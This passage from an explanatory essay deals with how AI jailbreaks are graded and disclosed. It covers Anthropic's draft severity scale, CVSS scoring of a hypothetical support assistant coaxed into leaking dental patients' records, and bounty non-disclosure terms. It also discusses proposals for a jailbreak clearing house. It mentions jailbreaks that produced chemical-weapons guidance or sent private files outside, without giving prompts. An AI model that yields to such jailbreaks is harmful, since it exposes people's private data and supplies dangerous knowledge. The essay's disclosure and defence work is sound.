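Moussouris predicted that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, and the new classifier does interrupt more routine debugging. It also sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic found could identify the same vulnerabilities, so it does very little to hinder an attacker looking for them. The disruption is justified mainly if the technique could also have found harder vulnerabilities, which no public test has shown.

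### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5's return. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes the proposal as explicitly modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws.

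The draft has five levels, from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. The three levels between them are low, medium and high. Each step up is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that greatly speeds up experts | Output that weaker models or public tools can match |
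| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Many different attacks | A single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to produce a working attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A technique that is already public | One that takes months of specialist work to find |

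The sum of the four scores determines the level. Reviewers can then raise the level but never lower it. They might raise it if the model revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer could not quickly fix the weakness.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a common piece of logging software. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, they would have gained a great deal. If someone jailbreaks a model to find the same flaw today, the gain is zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

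Under this rule, Amazon's bypass would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. That rating is convenient for Anthropic, which published the draft, but the rule is reasonable because blocking help that anyone can get elsewhere does little to protect the public.

Under this rule, the severity rating depends heavily on what the jailbreak is compared with. If weaker models count as existing tools, one carelessly guarded model can lower the rating of the same jailbreak on every other model. Several companies with the same weakness could each call it harmless by pointing to the others. An independent reviewer could at least apply the same comparison to all of them.

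Adding the scores can also hide a dangerous result. A secret technique that gives experts a large advantage on one kind of attack could get a lower total than an easy, public one that gives novices a small advantage on many kinds. Reviewers can raise the level in such cases, but only if they notice the problem.

CNAS proposes judging severity on four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. "Unlocks" means how dangerous the resulting content is, and "diffusion" means how many people can reproduce the technique. The most useful addition is depth, which separates a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that works throughout a long task. The UK AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single answers on Fable 5 within hours but needed days to extend it to multi-step tasks.

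In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also proposed a rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scale counts how many models and companies a technique affects, which matters when deciding whom to warn.

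### Scoring a leak of customer records

Suppose the hotel employee from the previous section finds a wording that makes the shared support assistant return any dental patient's full record. On the CJS scale, severity depends first on how much the technique improves the employee's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A patient's record contains no hacking expertise, so the gain is zero and the leak is rated CJS-0.

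A reviewer could argue that unauthorised access is itself a gain, since no public tool would have fetched those records. Even then, the score would be the same for one record as for 3,000, and for a hotel booking as for a diagnosis, because no axis measures lost confidentiality. The draft lets reviewers raise a level at their discretion, but its examples of when to do so don't include the exposure of private data.

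This isn't a mistake in a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, but a company that used the scale to sort every jailbreak report would give the dental records the lowest priority.

CVSS, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10, handles this case better because it rates lost confidentiality separately from unauthorised changes to data and loss of service. In version 3.1, confidentiality impact is "high" if the attacker gets all the data in the affected component, or gets some data whose disclosure does direct, serious harm. It is "low" if the loss is limited or the attacker can't control which data comes out.

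For a flaw that exposes data but does no other damage, and whose effects stay within one component, the formula is:

$$\text{score} = 6.42 \times C + E$$

Here *C* is 0.56 for a high confidentiality impact and 0.22 for a low one. *E* measures how easy the flaw is to exploit, and is about 2.84 for an attacker who works over the internet with an ordinary login and needs no help from the victim. CVSS rounds the result up to one decimal place, and a flaw with no impact scores zero.

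| What the hotel employee can get | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|
| No other client's data | 0 |
| A few appointment times, with no choice of patient | 4.3 |
| Any patient's full record | 6.5 |
| Any patient's full record, but only under conditions outside the employee's control | 5.3 |

The CVSS score depends on what leaked, but not on how many patients were affected. A flaw that exposes patients' full records scores 6.5, or "medium", whether it affects 3,000 patients or three million. A higher score requires a flaw that is easier to exploit or does other damage as well.

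The last row is also hard to apply to language models. A jailbreak that works 6% of the time arguably depends on chance, which could justify the lower score of 5.3, but software can repeat the request until it works, so the low success rate may delay an attacker by only a few minutes. An operator should report the number of records, the kind of data and the number of attempts alongside the CVSS score.

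### Is a data-leaking jailbreak a security flaw?

It could be unclear whether the hotel employee should report the discovery as a jailbreak or as a security vulnerability. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Such programmes concentrate on traditional security problems, including theft of company data and access to other users' accounts. A jailbreak that returns another customer's records uses an excluded method to cause a problem that the programmes cover.

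The effect of a bypass is a better test of its severity than the method used. A leaked medical record harms the patient equally whether it escapes through a database error or a cleverly worded message. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, takes a similar approach. It treats flaws as security vulnerabilities if attackers could exploit them to cause near-term harm and a feasible fix exists. These generally include threats to a system's confidentiality and universal jailbreaks. Transluce handles most other weaknesses in a model's safeguards as behavioural flaws.

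The support assistant's leak meets Transluce's conditions. The software company that runs the assistant should be told first, because it controls the database and can fix the leak by stopping the database from returning one client's records to another. Telling only the model's provider could waste days, since strengthening the model's refusals wouldn't fix the database's permissions. The provider should also be told if the same technique works in other companies' applications.

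If real patients' records have leaked, the company must disclose the breach, though it can keep the technique secret. EU law generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it learns of a personal-data breach to inform the regulator. It must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. If testers extracted only canaries (fake records planted for the test), nobody's privacy has been breached and the company can fix the problem before disclosing it.

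### Missing channels and non-disclosure agreements

Someone who finds a jailbreak that extracts dangerous knowledge often has nowhere suitable to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on chemical weapons, and received only an automatic reply. Google prefers users to report problems through its products, but those forms only accept reports about individual answers and have no place to describe a technique.

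Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose work depends partly on developers taking outside reports seriously, so the two are not neutral. But the contract terms they quote support their complaint. Anthropic's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids participants to disclose them outside the programme without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed them. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

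There is a strong case for keeping a jailbreak secret while it still works, because an attacker could use it to get dangerous instructions. The case is weaker once the developer has fixed the problem, at least for withholding a general description that leaves out the prompts. Never disclosing the jailbreak also protects the developer's reputation and leaves customers unable to tell how often safeguards fail.

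Developers grade the reports they receive, often using criteria outsiders can't see. A company that has just advertised its resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to call a new jailbreak minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from acknowledging reports at all, since a written record could help someone prove negligence. They recommend a public grading rubric and appeals to an independent expert.

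These agreements are a particular problem when one technique works against several companies' models. Of FAR.AI's 500 expert-chosen jailbreaks, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 must have worked against both, though not necessarily in the same domain. A researcher who reported one of them under a typical agreement might not be allowed to warn the second company. Longpre and Appel (2025) warned in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that researchers often tell only one developer about flaws that affect many.

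The Frontier Model Forum lets its members share information about threats, which should help when Google and OpenAI have the same problem. But SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, isn't among the six members the forum lists.

Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 has looser terms. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also warn other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks and pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to the pressure on Anthropic after the suspension.

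### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has served as a neutral go-between in software security. It receives reports of vulnerabilities, contacts the affected companies and coordinates publication after a confidential period for repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearing house that would grade jailbreaks by one standard, alert every affected developer at once and publish how long each developer takes to fix them.

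FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is an early step in this direction. This open-source tool, built by researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities, sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, so researchers no longer have to find the right person at each company. The companies still decide whether to respond.

In ordinary software, the prospect of a flaw being published gives a slow company a reason to fix it. Publication also helps customers, who can install an update or switch off the faulty feature. Customers can't repair a hosted model, so publishing a working jailbreak for weapons knowledge mostly helps attackers. Publishing still carries some risk after a fix. The UK AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had blocked, and a published technique would give others a starting point for finding them.

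A clearing house could pressure a slow developer without releasing the jailbreak technique. For example, it could announce that a named model has a severe, unrepaired jailbreak and that the developer has known about it for 60 days. Attackers would learn that a weakness exists, which they probably assume already, while customers could move sensitive work elsewhere. The prompts could remain secret even after the fix.

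For leaks of confidential data, early warning is more useful because operators can act on it. If a technique gets assistants to send private files to outside servers, an operator can disconnect the file store the same day and wait for the provider's repair. The clearing house should warn affected operators privately, perhaps within hours, and tell them which connection to switch off without explaining how to exploit it. The warning could leak if thousands of operators receive it, so it should include as little about the technique as possible.

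A central collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would also attract thieves. The clearing house could reduce the damage from a theft by deleting working prompts once the affected companies have reproduced the problem. It would need funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies it grades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers fund the bounties, which is workable if the developers have no say over individual ratings.

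Axios reports that a US government clearing house created under a June executive order would probably handle jailbreak reports, and CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models across the industry. Government experts could have checked quickly whether other models matched Fable 5's results in Amazon's test. But after the June suspension, a company might hesitate to report a jailbreak to a government that could take its product offline. Companies would be more willing to report if the government published the severity level at which it would restrict a model and the evidence it would need.
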